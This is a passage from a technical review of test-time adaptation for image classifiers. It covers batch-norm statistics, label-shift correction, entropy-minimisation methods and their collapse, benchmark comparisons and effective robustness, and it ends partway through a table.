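Burns and Steinhardt's remedy is to keep the stored statistics in the last layers and re-estimate only the earlier ones. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which most classes share, while later layers respond to patterns specific to particular classes, so a change in class proportions disturbs the later statistics most. When they kept the stored statistics in the last 16 of the network's 37 BN layers, accuracy stayed high even with one class. Keeping them in the first 16 layers did not help. This fits the finding by Benz and colleagues that corruption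 lowers accuracy mainly through its effect on the layers nearest the image, which the remedy still adapts. The difference between early and late layers was smaller on TinyImageNet-C, a corrupted set of reduced ImageNet pictures. A developer without labelled target images has no direct way to check how many layers to leave out.

### Correcting the outputs instead

Label shift alone calls for reweighting the classes at the output, as with the foxes and deer in the first section. Write p for source probabilities and q for target ones. Bayes' rule gives, for the source and the target:

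p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

q(y | x) = p(x | y) q(y) / q(x)

Under label shift, p(x | y) is the same in both lines. Solving the first line for p(x | y) and substituting it into the second gives:

q(y | x) = [q(y) / p(y)] × p(y | x) × [p(x) / q(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so it is enough to multiply each of the model's probabilities by q(y) / p(y), the ratio of the new class proportion to the old one, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

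In the two-class example, a case with x = 0.3 originally has a 77% chance of being in the upper class. The ratios are 1/4 for the upper class and 7/4 for the lower one, so the corrected chance is 32% and the label changes. The boundary moves from 0 to 0.49, and the overall error falls to 1.4%, compared with 2.3% for the untouched model and 27% after BN adaptation.

Total error falls because the model now gets only 0.6% of the common class wrong, down from 2.3%, but it gets 6.5% of the rare class wrong, up from 2.3%. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) saw the same effect on real images in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. When the shift was extreme, correcting the outputs slightly raised accuracy but substantially lowered the average recall across classes, where recall is the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly. If the rare class is cancer, a developer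 may not want the correction even though it reduces total error.

The formula requires q(y), and the target images have no labels. Lipton and colleagues recover it from the model's mistakes on labelled source images. Under label shift, a fixed model confuses any two classes as often as it did before, so the share of images it assigns to each class depends only on the new proportions. In the example, the model assigns 85.8% of the target cases to the lower class. It recognises 97.7% of that class and wrongly adds 2.3% of the other, so:

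0.858 = 0.977 × q + 0.023 × (1 − q)

The solution is q = 0.875, the true value. With more classes, there is one such equation for each. The method works even if the model is biased or inaccurate, but every class must occur in the training data and the model must distinguish the classes to some degree. Lipton and colleagues proved an upper bound on the squared error of the estimated ratios. The bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of labelled source images and unlabelled target images, and grows quickly as the classes become harder to distinguish.

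An older method, expectation maximisation, starts from the source proportions and repeats two steps until the estimate settles:

1. Correct the probabilities for every target image, using the current estimate of q(y).
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the target images to get a new estimate.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, proved that this procedure always reaches the best-fitting proportions. The procedure assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that when it gives images an 80% probability of belonging to a class, about 80% of them do. Neural networks are often overconfident, so Alexandari and colleagues first divide the network's class scores by a constant and add an offset for each class, choosing both on held-out source images.

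They tested the methods on CIFAR-10 with 8,000 held-out source images, 8,000 unlabelled target images and very uneven class proportions. Converted to percentage points, the typical error in a class's estimated share was about 0.9 for expectation maximisation without calibration, 0.15 with calibration, and 0.3 for the confusion-matrix method of Lipton and colleagues.

With calibration, correcting the outputs raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 5.8 points when the class proportions were very uneven and by 0.8 when they were mildly uneven. On retinal photographs, where 73% of the source images showed healthy retinas, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points when the healthy share fell to 50% and by 3.7 when it rose to 90%. Without calibration, those two gains were 2.2 and 1.6 points.

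Zhang and colleagues reduced the estimation error further on CIFAR-10. Their method first counts the classes among the model's most confident predictions, then updates the count one image at a time. But they found that correcting the outputs with these better estimates did not significantly change accuracy, except under the most extreme shifts. This is less encouraging than the results of Alexandari and colleagues.

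In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) extend the correction to combinations of a class and another attribute, such as a disease and a patient's demographic group. They train the model to predict both, then estimate how common each combination is in the target data. They say the approach is unlikely to help when the images themselves change, as in fog or with a new scanner.

### Borders and mixtures

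BN adaptation can also lower accuracy when the class proportions stay the same and every image keeps its correct label, for example when a change affects only part of the image. In Burns and Steinhardt's example, a channel has two positions. The value at the first is centred on 2 for one class and 6 for the other, and the model separates the classes at 4. The value at the second is centred on 4 for both classes and is irrelevant to the label. The mean over the whole channel is 4.

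A black border now sets the second position to 0. The informative position is unchanged, so the model's accuracy is unchanged before alignment. But the channel's mean falls to 2, the centre of the lower class. Alignment maps this new mean onto the old mean of 4, which is also the decision boundary. The centre of the lower class therefore lands on the boundary, and the model misclassifies half of that class. The ratio of the old and new variances affects how far the values spread around 4, but the centre of the class stays at 4 whatever the ratio.

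Burns and Steinhardt blacked out the edges of pictures, leaving only the central quarter of the area visible. This alone reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 65.0%, and adaptation reduced it further to 52.5%. On TinyImageNet, adaptation cut accuracy from 22.6% to 11.8%. As expected, the network's activations showed that adaptation lowered accuracy because the border had changed the channel means, so the new statistics rescaled the centre of the picture, where the original ones were more appropriate.

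The third failure occurs when some images in a mixture need no adjustment. Suppose one class contains two kinds of picture, with x centred on −9 for the first and −1 for the second, and the model recognises the class whenever x is below 0. The two kinds are equally common in training, but in use the first makes up three quarters of the class, although neither kind has itself changed. The class mean therefore falls from −5 to −7, and BN adaptation applied to this class alone adds 2 to every value to align the means. This moves the centre of the second kind from −1 to +1, across the boundary. The error for the class rises from 4% to 21%, or to 24% if the variances are aligned as well.

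Ordinary training creates such a mixture. Developers often add a black margin to each training picture and then crop it at random, so that the network learns to handle objects in different positions. Many training pictures therefore have a black strip along an edge, but test pictures don't. In one channel that Burns and Steinhardt examined, the strips produced a spike of high values. The channel's mean was lower on test pictures because they had no strips, and BN adaptation compensated by raising all the other values, which had been correct.

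This explains why BN adaptation lowered accuracy even on ordinary test images that had not shifted. The remedy is to apply the training augmentations to the target images when estimating the statistics, then classify the unaltered images.

| Test images | Stored statistics | BN adaptation | BN adaptation with training alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 92.8% | 94.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
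| ImageNet | 76.1% | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 41.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 43.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 63.8% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

The remedy removes the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet and almost all of it on ImageNet. It also improves results on two of the three corrupted sets, but on ImageNet-C it loses 3.6 of the 8.8 points that plain adaptation gained, so it is not a safe default.

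### Texture, style and confidence

The last three rows of the table use the same ResNet-50 and the same 1,000 classes, so we can compare kinds of shift. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs whose collectors tried to repeat the way ImageNet was made. Stylized ImageNet, used here as a test set, contains the repainted pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used for training. BN adaptation raised accuracy by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C and 3.1 on Stylized ImageNet, but lowered it by 2.3 on ImageNetV2.

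Burns and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the network's channels measure. If ImageNet classifiers rely mainly on texture, as Geirhos and colleagues argued, most channels describe texture and style. Corruption and repainting change those properties, and so change the statistics that BN adaptation can reset. New photographs of the same kinds of object have much the same texture as the old ones, and more abstract changes, such as a different pose, may barely affect the channels. Burns and Steinhardt also cite earlier work in which matching the BN statistics of two pictures was enough to transfer the style of one to the other. On this view, BN adaptation transfers the style of the source images to the target images.

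The evidence supports part of this account. Schneider and colleagues likewise found little benefit on two other sets of photographs, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, whose difficulty does not come mainly from texture. Burns and Steinhardt report a relative improvement of 43% on Stylized ImageNet, but that figure is large because accuracy started at 7.1%. Adaptation removed only about 3% of the errors there, against 14% on ImageNet-C. If BN adaptation worked well whenever style changed, it should have done better on Stylized ImageNet, where the pictures differ from ordinary photographs in little else. A painter's brushwork probably changes different parts of a picture in different ways, which violates the scale-and-offset condition.

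The loss on ImageNetV2 also comes from a mismatch in image alterations rather than from the new photographs. When the statistics come from images altered as in training, the loss disappears and accuracy ends up 0.6 points above that of the unadapted model. BN adaptation done this way is close to harmless on ImageNetV2, but it recovers almost none of the 13 points that the model lost in moving there from ImageNet.

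Adaptation has a clearer benefit for calibration, which is how closely the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. A score of 10 means an average gap of 10 percentage points.

| Test images | Calibration error, stored statistics | Calibration error, BN adaptation |
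|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 25.0 | 15.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 30.9 | 12.9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

On Stylized ImageNet, the adapted model still gets nine out of ten pictures wrong, but it is much less confident about them, which is useful if a person reviews the uncertain cases. On ImageNetV2, calibration hardly changes, and Burns and Steinhardt measured a slightly worse calibration score, 10.9, with the training changes that restored the model's accuracy.

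### When appearance and class proportions change together

A camera in a new place may record different subjects in different light. BN adaptation suits the change in light and correcting the model's outputs suits the change in subjects, but the two are difficult to combine. The confusion method for estimating class proportions assumes a fixed model, while BN adaptation changes the model slightly for each batch, in a way that depends on those proportions.

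In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest, then tested it on corrupted pictures in batches of 64. When the test classes were uneven in the same direction, BN adaptation raised accuracy from 56.8% to 78.6%. With equal classes, it raised accuracy from 44.7% to 53.2%. When the order was reversed, so that the rarest training class became the most common, accuracy fell from 33.9% to 25.2%. The harm therefore grows as the test mix moves away from the training mix behind the stored statistics, and uneven classes alone do not cause it.

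On ImageNet-C, by contrast, adaptation raised accuracy from 16.6% to 27.2% in Park and colleagues' tests, even with the order reversed. This is probably because 64 pictures drawn from 1,000 classes still cover many subjects, so no single class dominates the batch statistics.

Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, tested a general repair on 560 pairs of source and target data, mostly by changing the class proportions in existing datasets. Under severe changes, BN adaptation did worse than the unadapted model on their image datasets. Their repair has two parts:

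1. Before adapting, choose target images so that the model's predicted classes are equally common.
2. After adapting, estimate the true proportions and correct the outputs with the ratio q(y) / p(y).

With both parts, BN adaptation often beat every other method tested under the most extreme shifts, including methods that need much more computation. When the proportions had barely changed, correcting the outputs made results slightly worse. The repair also needs a collection of target images and access to source data, which may be unavailable to a system that must label each batch as it arrives.

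*pFedBBN* (2025) instead balances the statistics themselves. It keeps a separate mean and variance for each predicted class and gives every class equal weight when combining them. In the two-class example, the class means of −2 and 2 average to 0 however common each class is, so the harmful shift of 1.5 would not occur. But the method relies on class predictions from the model under repair, which are least reliable when the images have changed most.

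Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, train a small additional network, DART, to correct the errors that BN adaptation causes. Before deployment, they adapt the classifier to many batches of labelled training images with random class proportions. DART receives the average prediction and average confidence for each batch, and learns to transform the classifier's scores so that they give the correct labels. It needs the confidence because, when one class dominates heavily, the adapted classifier's predictions become so uncertain that their average looks evenly spread across the classes again.

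The table gives Jang and Chung's results on the most severe corruptions, with the paper's imbalance ratios converted to the share of the most common class. On ImageNet-C, the dominant class changes during the stream of images, and they use a variant of DART that intervenes only when it detects a severe imbalance.

| Test images | Share of commonest class | No adaptation | BN adaptation | BN adaptation + DART |
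|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 71.7% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 24% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet-C | 0.1% | 18.0% | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 50% | 18.0% | 19.8% | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 83% | 18.0% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 99.8% | 18.1% | 3.4% | 8.2% |

DART restores the full benefit of adaptation when there are ten classes. With 1,000 classes it restores only a little, and the unadapted model is the best of the three once a single class makes up most of the stream, as would happen if a camera pointed at one subject for several minutes.

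DART also cannot make adaptation worthwhile when new statistics have little to fix. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected photographs for the CIFAR-10 classes, the unadapted network scored 88.3% when the most common class made up 40% of the images. BN adaptation reduced accuracy to 64.6%, and DART brought it back to 85.6%, still below the unadapted network.

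## Training on unlabelled images, mixed streams and models without batch normalisation

When BN adaptation doesn't repair the model enough, a developer can train some of its weights on the unlabelled target images. This also works for transformers and other models that have no stored statistics to replace. There are no correct labels to compare predictions with, so the loss has to be computed from the predictions themselves.

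### Entropy as a substitute for labels

The best-known method of this kind is TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in *Tent* (2020). Its loss is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

With two classes, a prediction of 50% and 50% has an entropy of 0.69, while 90% and 10% gives 0.33 and 99% and 1% gives 0.06. Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted pictures, predictions with low entropy were more often correct and heavier corruption raised the entropy. For each batch, TENT does the following:

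1. It computes a fresh mean and variance in every BN layer, as BN adaptation does.
2. It labels the images.
3. It moves each layer's scale γ and offset β a small step in the direction that lowers the batch's average entropy.

The training step comes last, so it benefits only the next batch. γ and β together make up less than 1% of the weights, and TENT freezes the rest to keep training fast and stable.

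On ImageNet-C, TENT brought an ordinary ResNet-50 to 56.0% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for BN adaptation in the same tests. This is only about two points below the network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, and TENT needs no change to the original training. When a model trained on photographs of house numbers was tested on handwritten digits, TENT cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. But when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, TENT raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

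A little algebra suggests why a poor starting model can get worse. With two classes, let p be the probability of one class and z = ln(p / (1 − p)) its log-odds. The derivative of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z × p(1 − p)

so a step that lowers the entropy changes z in proportion to z × p(1 − p), which has the same sign as z. Each image therefore pushes its own prediction further towards the class that is already ahead, whether or not that class is correct. The push is 0 at a probability of 50%, peaks at 0.22 near 82%, and falls to 0.05 at 99%. All the images share the same γ and β, so a confident majority can correct uncertain cases if it is mostly right and spoil them if it is mostly wrong.

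### Training on predicted labels

Self-training treats the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct. The simplest form keeps only the predictions above a chosen confidence and trains on them with the usual loss, −ln p. With two classes, this changes the log-odds in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.5 at a probability of 50% but 0.01 at 99%. The confidence threshold matters because the least certain images would otherwise have the most influence. On the most severe CIFAR-10-C corruptions, Wang and colleagues measured errors of 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with BN adaptation, 15.7% with pseudo-labels and 14.3% with TENT.

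SHOT, another widely used method, freezes the final classifier and trains the layers before it. It combines pseudo-labels with this loss:

average entropy of the predictions − entropy of the average prediction

The first term is lower when predictions are confident, and the second is lower when they are spread evenly across classes. If a two-class model assigns every image to the same class with certainty, the loss is 0. If it assigns half the images to each class with certainty, the loss is −0.69, which is better. The second term therefore discourages the model from assigning every image to one class, but it can cause errors when most of the target images belong to one class.

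A deployed camera may record fog, then darkness, then fog again, without any signal that conditions have changed. Continual test-time adaptation keeps training a model through such a sequence without resetting it to the original. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe two main dangers. The model can forget what it learned from the source data, and early mistakes can cause wrong updates that lead to more mistakes. CoTTA, the method that started this line of research in 2022, uses a slowly changing copy of the model to produce steadier pseudo-labels. It also restores randomly chosen weights to their original values during adaptation.

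### How a model collapses

Minimising entropy can produce a useless model, because a model that assigns every image to one class with complete certainty has an entropy of 0, the lowest possible value. TENT trains on whole batches to make this less likely, but its loss does not rule it out.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, showed that unsupervised training can fail badly. They used MEMO, which makes several altered copies of one image, averages the model's predictions for them and updates the model to lower the entropy of that average. They tested it both with the model reset after every image and with all the updates kept. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over 14 corruptions.

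| Weights updated | Reset after each image | Never reset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| All layers | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| First layer only | 46.6% | 46.4% |
| First block of layers only | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Last layer only | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Updating all layers helped slightly when Lee and colleagues discarded each update, but reduced accuracy to 1.8% when the updates accumulated. They attribute the loss to distortion of the features learned in the original training. When they updated only the first block, accumulating the updates worked better than discarding them. As with BN adaptation, the early layers most needed repair, and freezing the later ones preserved what the model had learned about objects. On CIFAR-10-C, training only the first two layers without resets raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.5%, compared with 69.7% for training all layers. The best layers to train depend on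 the kind of shift, as Lee and colleagues also found with labelled images.

TENT can also collapse, even though it trains few weights. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, ran it on the ImageNet-C corruptions one after another without resetting it. After the first three corruption types, its accuracy fell rapidly to 0% on both corrupted and ordinary photographs.

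In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), the same group tracked how a group-normalised ResNet-50 collapsed while running TENT on photographs with Gaussian noise. Training was stable at middle severity. At the highest severity, the gradients, which set the size and direction of each update, suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero, and the model ended up giving nearly every image the same label. A few images with very large gradients appeared to trigger the collapse.

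### Filtering and resetting

EATA, the method in the 2022 paper, adds three safeguards to TENT. It ignores images whose prediction entropy is above a threshold, which is 0.4 × ln 1000, or 2.76, for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It gives more weight to the remaining images with more certain predictions, so an image with an entropy of 0.76 counts about seven times as much as one just below the threshold. It also skips images whose predictions closely resemble the average of earlier ones, since they would add little.

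The third safeguard is a penalty on changes to important weights:

penalty = λ × [ω₁(θ₁ − θ₁⁰)² + ω₂(θ₂ − θ₂⁰)² + …]

Here θ is a weight's current value, θ⁰ is its original value, and ω is an estimate of how much the model's predictions on ordinary images depend on that weight. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

On photographs with the most severe Gaussian noise, filtering by entropy reduced the error from TENT's 71.6% to 65.7%, and skipping similar images reduced it to 65.0%. Together, the two methods cut the number of images used for training from 50,000 to 19,121. The penalty hardly improved accuracy on corrupted images, but it kept accuracy on ordinary photographs close to its original level, even without resets.

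EATA needs unlabelled, unshifted images to estimate ω. The 2022 paper proposes using a detector to pick them out of the incoming stream and finds that about 500 are enough. *RDumb* (2023) points out that the official code instead uses clean ImageNet validation images, which a deployed system might not have.

SAR, the method in the 2023 paper, needs no such images. It uses the same entropy threshold but changes the training objective to:

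min over θ, max over small changes ε to the weights, of H(x; θ + ε)

This steers the model towards weights where a small change hardly affects the entropy, so one bad update does less damage. SAR also tracks the average entropy and restores the original weights if it falls too low. Although the training aims to lower entropy, an average close to zero suggests that the model has collapsed.

The safeguards help in different cases. Niu and colleagues tested a vision transformer on severely corrupted images sorted by class. Plain entropy minimisation gave 47.6% accuracy, filtering raised it to 53.1%, the new objective to 54.5%, and resetting to 58.2%. The gain from resetting came entirely from snow and frost, with accuracy on snow rising from 19.7% to 49.1%.

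### Models without stored statistics

Group-normalisation and layer-normalisation layers also have a learned γ and β, so TENT, EATA and SAR can train them in the same way. The layers compute their statistics from one image at a time, so an unusual batch cannot distort them. Niu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, using three streams that are difficult for batch normalisation.

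| Model and method | 15 corruptions mixed | One image at a time | Images sorted by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm., unadapted | 18.0% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| with TENT | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| with EATA | 26.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50, group norm., unadapted | 30.6% | 30.6% | 30.6% |
| with TENT | 13.4% | 21.5% | 22.0% |
| with EATA | 38.1% | 36.5% | 31.6% |
| with SAR | 38.3% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
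| Vision transformer, layer norm., unadapted | 29.9% | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| with TENT | 16.5% | 47.7% | 47.3% |
| with EATA | 55.7% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| with SAR | 57.1% | 56.3% | 58.0% |

Replacing batch normalisation removes one cause of failure but does not prevent collapse. TENT made the group-normalised network worse on all three streams. Its average for the transformer combines very different results. On the sorted stream, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 69.3% on fog but fell from 6.7% to 1.4% on shot noise. The effect also depends on severity. On a milder mixture, TENT improved the same transformer from 53.8% to 70.2%, almost as much as SAR did.

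A developer who has to keep a batch-normalised model can avoid the worst single-image results by storing recent images. The EATA paper tested this with a window of the 64 most recent images, which raised TENT's accuracy on severe Gaussian noise from 0.1% to 29.5%. The unadapted network scored 2.2%. MEMO resets after every image, so the type of stream hardly affects it, but it is slow. On one graphics processor, it took 55,980 seconds to process 50,000 images with the group-normalised network, while SAR took 115 seconds.

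### Mixed and single-image streams since 2025

Mixed corruptions remain difficult because different corruptions require different updates. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer separately on each ImageNet-C corruption and compared the directions in which its weights moved. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, where 1 means identical directions, and the direction for one corruption had almost nothing in common with those for some of the others.

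Their method, MoETTA, therefore learns several adjustments to γ and β in each layer, which the paper calls experts. A small router chooses one for each image, and the layer adds it to the frozen original values. An extra loss term spreads the images across the experts. Without that term, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 26.3%.

| Stream | Unadapted | TENT | SAR | MoETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed ImageNet-C corruptions | 55.5% | 63.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
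| With artworks, sketches and difficult photographs added | 54.2% | 61.0% | 58.7% | 65.1% |
| With ordinary ImageNet photographs added as well | 55.9% | 62.3% | 60.0% | 66.2% |

MoETTA takes about 2.5 times as long as running the model without adaptation, only slightly longer than TENT. In Fan and colleagues' tests, TENT raised a transformer's accuracy by almost eight points from 55.5%, a larger gain than SAR's. Niu and colleagues had found that TENT collapsed on mixed corruptions of the same severity, but their transformer started from 29.9%. A better starting model probably gives entropy training more correct predictions to reinforce.

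On single-image streams, runs of an entropy method can reach nearly the same entropy but differ widely in accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of DeYO, a more recent entropy method, on images with zoom blur, with only the random seed changed. The final entropy stayed between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. An operator without labels could not have used the entropy to identify the most accurate run.

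Shamsi and colleagues propose training several sets of normalisation weights at once, with a loss term that keeps them different, and averaging their predictions. On single images, a transformer reached 63.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 60.6% with DeYO. The method did not reliably prevent collapse when the classes were unbalanced. On foggy images, a group-normalised ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 33.6% without adaptation, 1.0% with DeYO, and 1.4% to 4.3% with three ways of combining several adapted sets of weights.

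### A common benchmark

Researchers who introduce a method usually choose its settings, starting model and test data. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 methods under common conditions, using a benchmark called TTAB. The benchmark covers corruptions, new photographs, changes of artistic style, spurious correlations, label shift and gradual change. Zhao and colleagues used the correct labels to choose the learning rate and the number of training steps, which no deployed system could do, so the results estimate the best each method can achieve.

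Zhao and colleagues found that the methods depend heavily on tuning. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, TENT's accuracy ranged from 73.7% to 14.5% as they varied those two settings, and SHOT's ranged from 74.1% to 9.7%. Tuning was hard even with labels. When they used labels to choose the best version of the model for each batch in turn, accuracy rose for the first few batches and then dropped quickly, because a model that fits one batch too closely is a poor starting point for the next.

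Models that handled corruption better before adaptation generally had higher accuracy after it. Training with AugMix or a similar method made the original model more robust but reduced the gain from adaptation. Zhao and colleagues present this smaller gain as an adverse effect, though the fully trained AugMix and PixMix models still had the highest final accuracy.

Their third finding is that no method handles every common shift. The table gives some of their error rates as accuracies. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the Waterbirds column gives accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background. T3A keeps the network's features fixed and updates a prototype, or typical example, for each class from its most confident predictions.

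| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | PACS | Waterbirds | Severe label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 55.7% | 87.2% | 60.5% | 70.9% | 92.2% |
| BN adaptation | 72.5% | 81.0% | 72.4% | 61.9% | 22.2% |
| TENT, no reset | 78.3% | 82.1% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 23.7% |
| SHOT, no reset | 79.0% | 85.2% | 82.2% | 73.0% | 60.9% |
| T3A | 59.7% | 87.5% | 69.0% | 77.7% | 84.1% |
| MEMO, with resets | 61.9% | 89.2% | 60.6% | 65.7% | 99.9% |

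SHOT is the best of these on corruptions and changes of style, but it loses accuracy on the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and much more under label shift. T3A does best on Waterbirds but gains little on corruptions. TENT and SHOT improve on Waterbirds only when labels are used to choose their settings, which is impractical. MEMO's 99.9% is probably also largely due to choosing settings with labels. If nearly all the images in a batch belong to one class, a model that has collapsed to predicting that class scores nearly perfectly, so choosing settings by their accuracy on the labels would favour that model.

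Results for MEMO also differ widely between laboratories. When Zhao and colleagues kept its updates instead of resetting the model, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell to 14.8%, whereas Lee and colleagues had measured a small gain from training all layers without resets.

### Facial expressions across real datasets

Most of these tests use artificial corruptions. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) instead trained large vision transformers to recognise seven expressions in one dataset of faces and tested them on another. The three datasets, AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus, differ in the people they show and in their methods of collecting and labelling images. One case in the table uses the same dataset for training and testing.

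| Training → test | Unadapted | TENT | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet → RAF-DB | 72.2% | 74.8% | 70.5% | 74.3% |
| AffectNet → FERPlus | 58.8% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 66.3% |
| FERPlus → AffectNet | 41.8% | 39.7% | 53.2% | 43.2% |
| FERPlus → RAF-DB | 81.0% | 80.4% | 67.1% | 79.8% |
| RAF-DB → RAF-DB | 92.9% | 92.7% | 69.7% | 91.9% |

SHOT produced the largest gain, 11.34 points, when it adapted a FERPlus model to AffectNet. The same method lowered the FERPlus model's accuracy by 13.91 points on RAF-DB. CoTTA, although designed for long and changing streams, lowered accuracy in every transfer between datasets.

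Turnbull and colleagues conclude that TENT suits targets with cleaner labels than the source, SHOT suits targets with noisier labels, and T3A suits targets that look very different from the source. These rules rest on few cases, and the evidence for the T3A rule is mixed. AffectNet and FERPlus are the least similar pair by the paper's measure, yet T3A gained 7.5 points in one direction and only 1.4 in the other. SHOT's results may also reflect class proportions. It lost 23 points on RAF-DB even when the model had trained on RAF-DB and had no new dataset to adapt to. SHOT's loss favours an even spread of classes, which could cause this drop if some expressions are much more common than others.

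### When a prediction depends on other people's images

Re-estimating statistics from each batch can again make a picture's label depend on the rest of its batch, which fixed statistics were meant to prevent. For example, the two-class model from the previous section chooses the upper class when x is above 0. A picture with x = 0.3 might arrive in a batch of eight. If the other seven pictures average −0.5, the batch mean is −0.4, alignment moves the picture to 0.7 and the model chooses the upper class. If the other seven average 1, the mean is about 0.91, the picture moves to −0.61 and the model chooses the lower class.

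With group or layer normalisation, a prediction does not depend on the other images in the batch. But once a model trains on its inputs, its predictions depend on earlier images, even without batch normalisation. Resetting the model after every image removes this dependence, but the model then keeps nothing it learned from the stream.

A hospital that analyses the same scan twice may therefore get two different answers. To investigate a mistake, it needs a record of the model's weights at the time and, if the model uses batch statistics, of the other images in the batch. Operators can run a frozen copy alongside the adapting model and investigate when the two models' predictions diverge, but they need new labels to find out which is right.

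The same dependence creates a security risk. Fan and colleagues describe services that assemble batches from many devices' requests. In such a service, someone could submit images that change the label the model gives another user's picture, without access to that picture or to the model's weights. If the model keeps its updates, the effect can outlast the attack. Filtering by entropy protects only partly, because harmful images can still produce confident predictions. Keeping each customer's images and adapted weights separate confines the damage to that customer, and frequent resets limit how long it lasts.

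## Newly collected photographs: how far robust training carries over

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 18.9 points. But a deployed model often receives undamaged photographs from new people, places or cameras. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robust training also helps with these natural shifts, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. The models include 78 with ordinary training, 86 with robust training or a network design meant to have the same effect, and 30 trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains.

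### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on new ones too, so a higher score on shifted images may only mean that the model is better in general. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted images, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost five.

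They therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Write acc₁ for accuracy on ordinary test images and acc₂ for accuracy on shifted ones. The ordinarily trained models supply a baseline β, which gives the expected acc₂ for any acc₁:

β(x) = σ(w × logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The function σ reverses the logit, and w and b come from fitting a straight line to the logits of the two accuracies. Effective robustness, ρ, is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond this baseline:

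ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Relative robustness, τ, compares a model f′ that had robust training with the model f that it was based on:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Calculating ρ for the example requires a baseline. Suppose that w = 1 and that ordinary models with 80% accuracy fall to 70%. Their odds of a correct answer drop from 4 to 2.33, or 7/12 of the original. The same factor reduces the odds for ordinary models with 90% accuracy from 9 to 5.25, which is an accuracy of 84%. The first model therefore has an effective robustness of 75 − 70 = +5 points, and the second has 76 − 84 = −8 points.

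If the second model had been produced by training the first in a new way, its relative robustness would be 76 − 75 = +1. The new training would have raised accuracy on shifted images, but by much less than expected from the gain on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues count robust training as useful only if both measures are positive.

### Small gains on new photographs

The table describes four of the natural test sets. The last column gives r², the share of the variation between ordinary models that the baseline explains.

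| Test set | Contents | r² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure | 1.00 |
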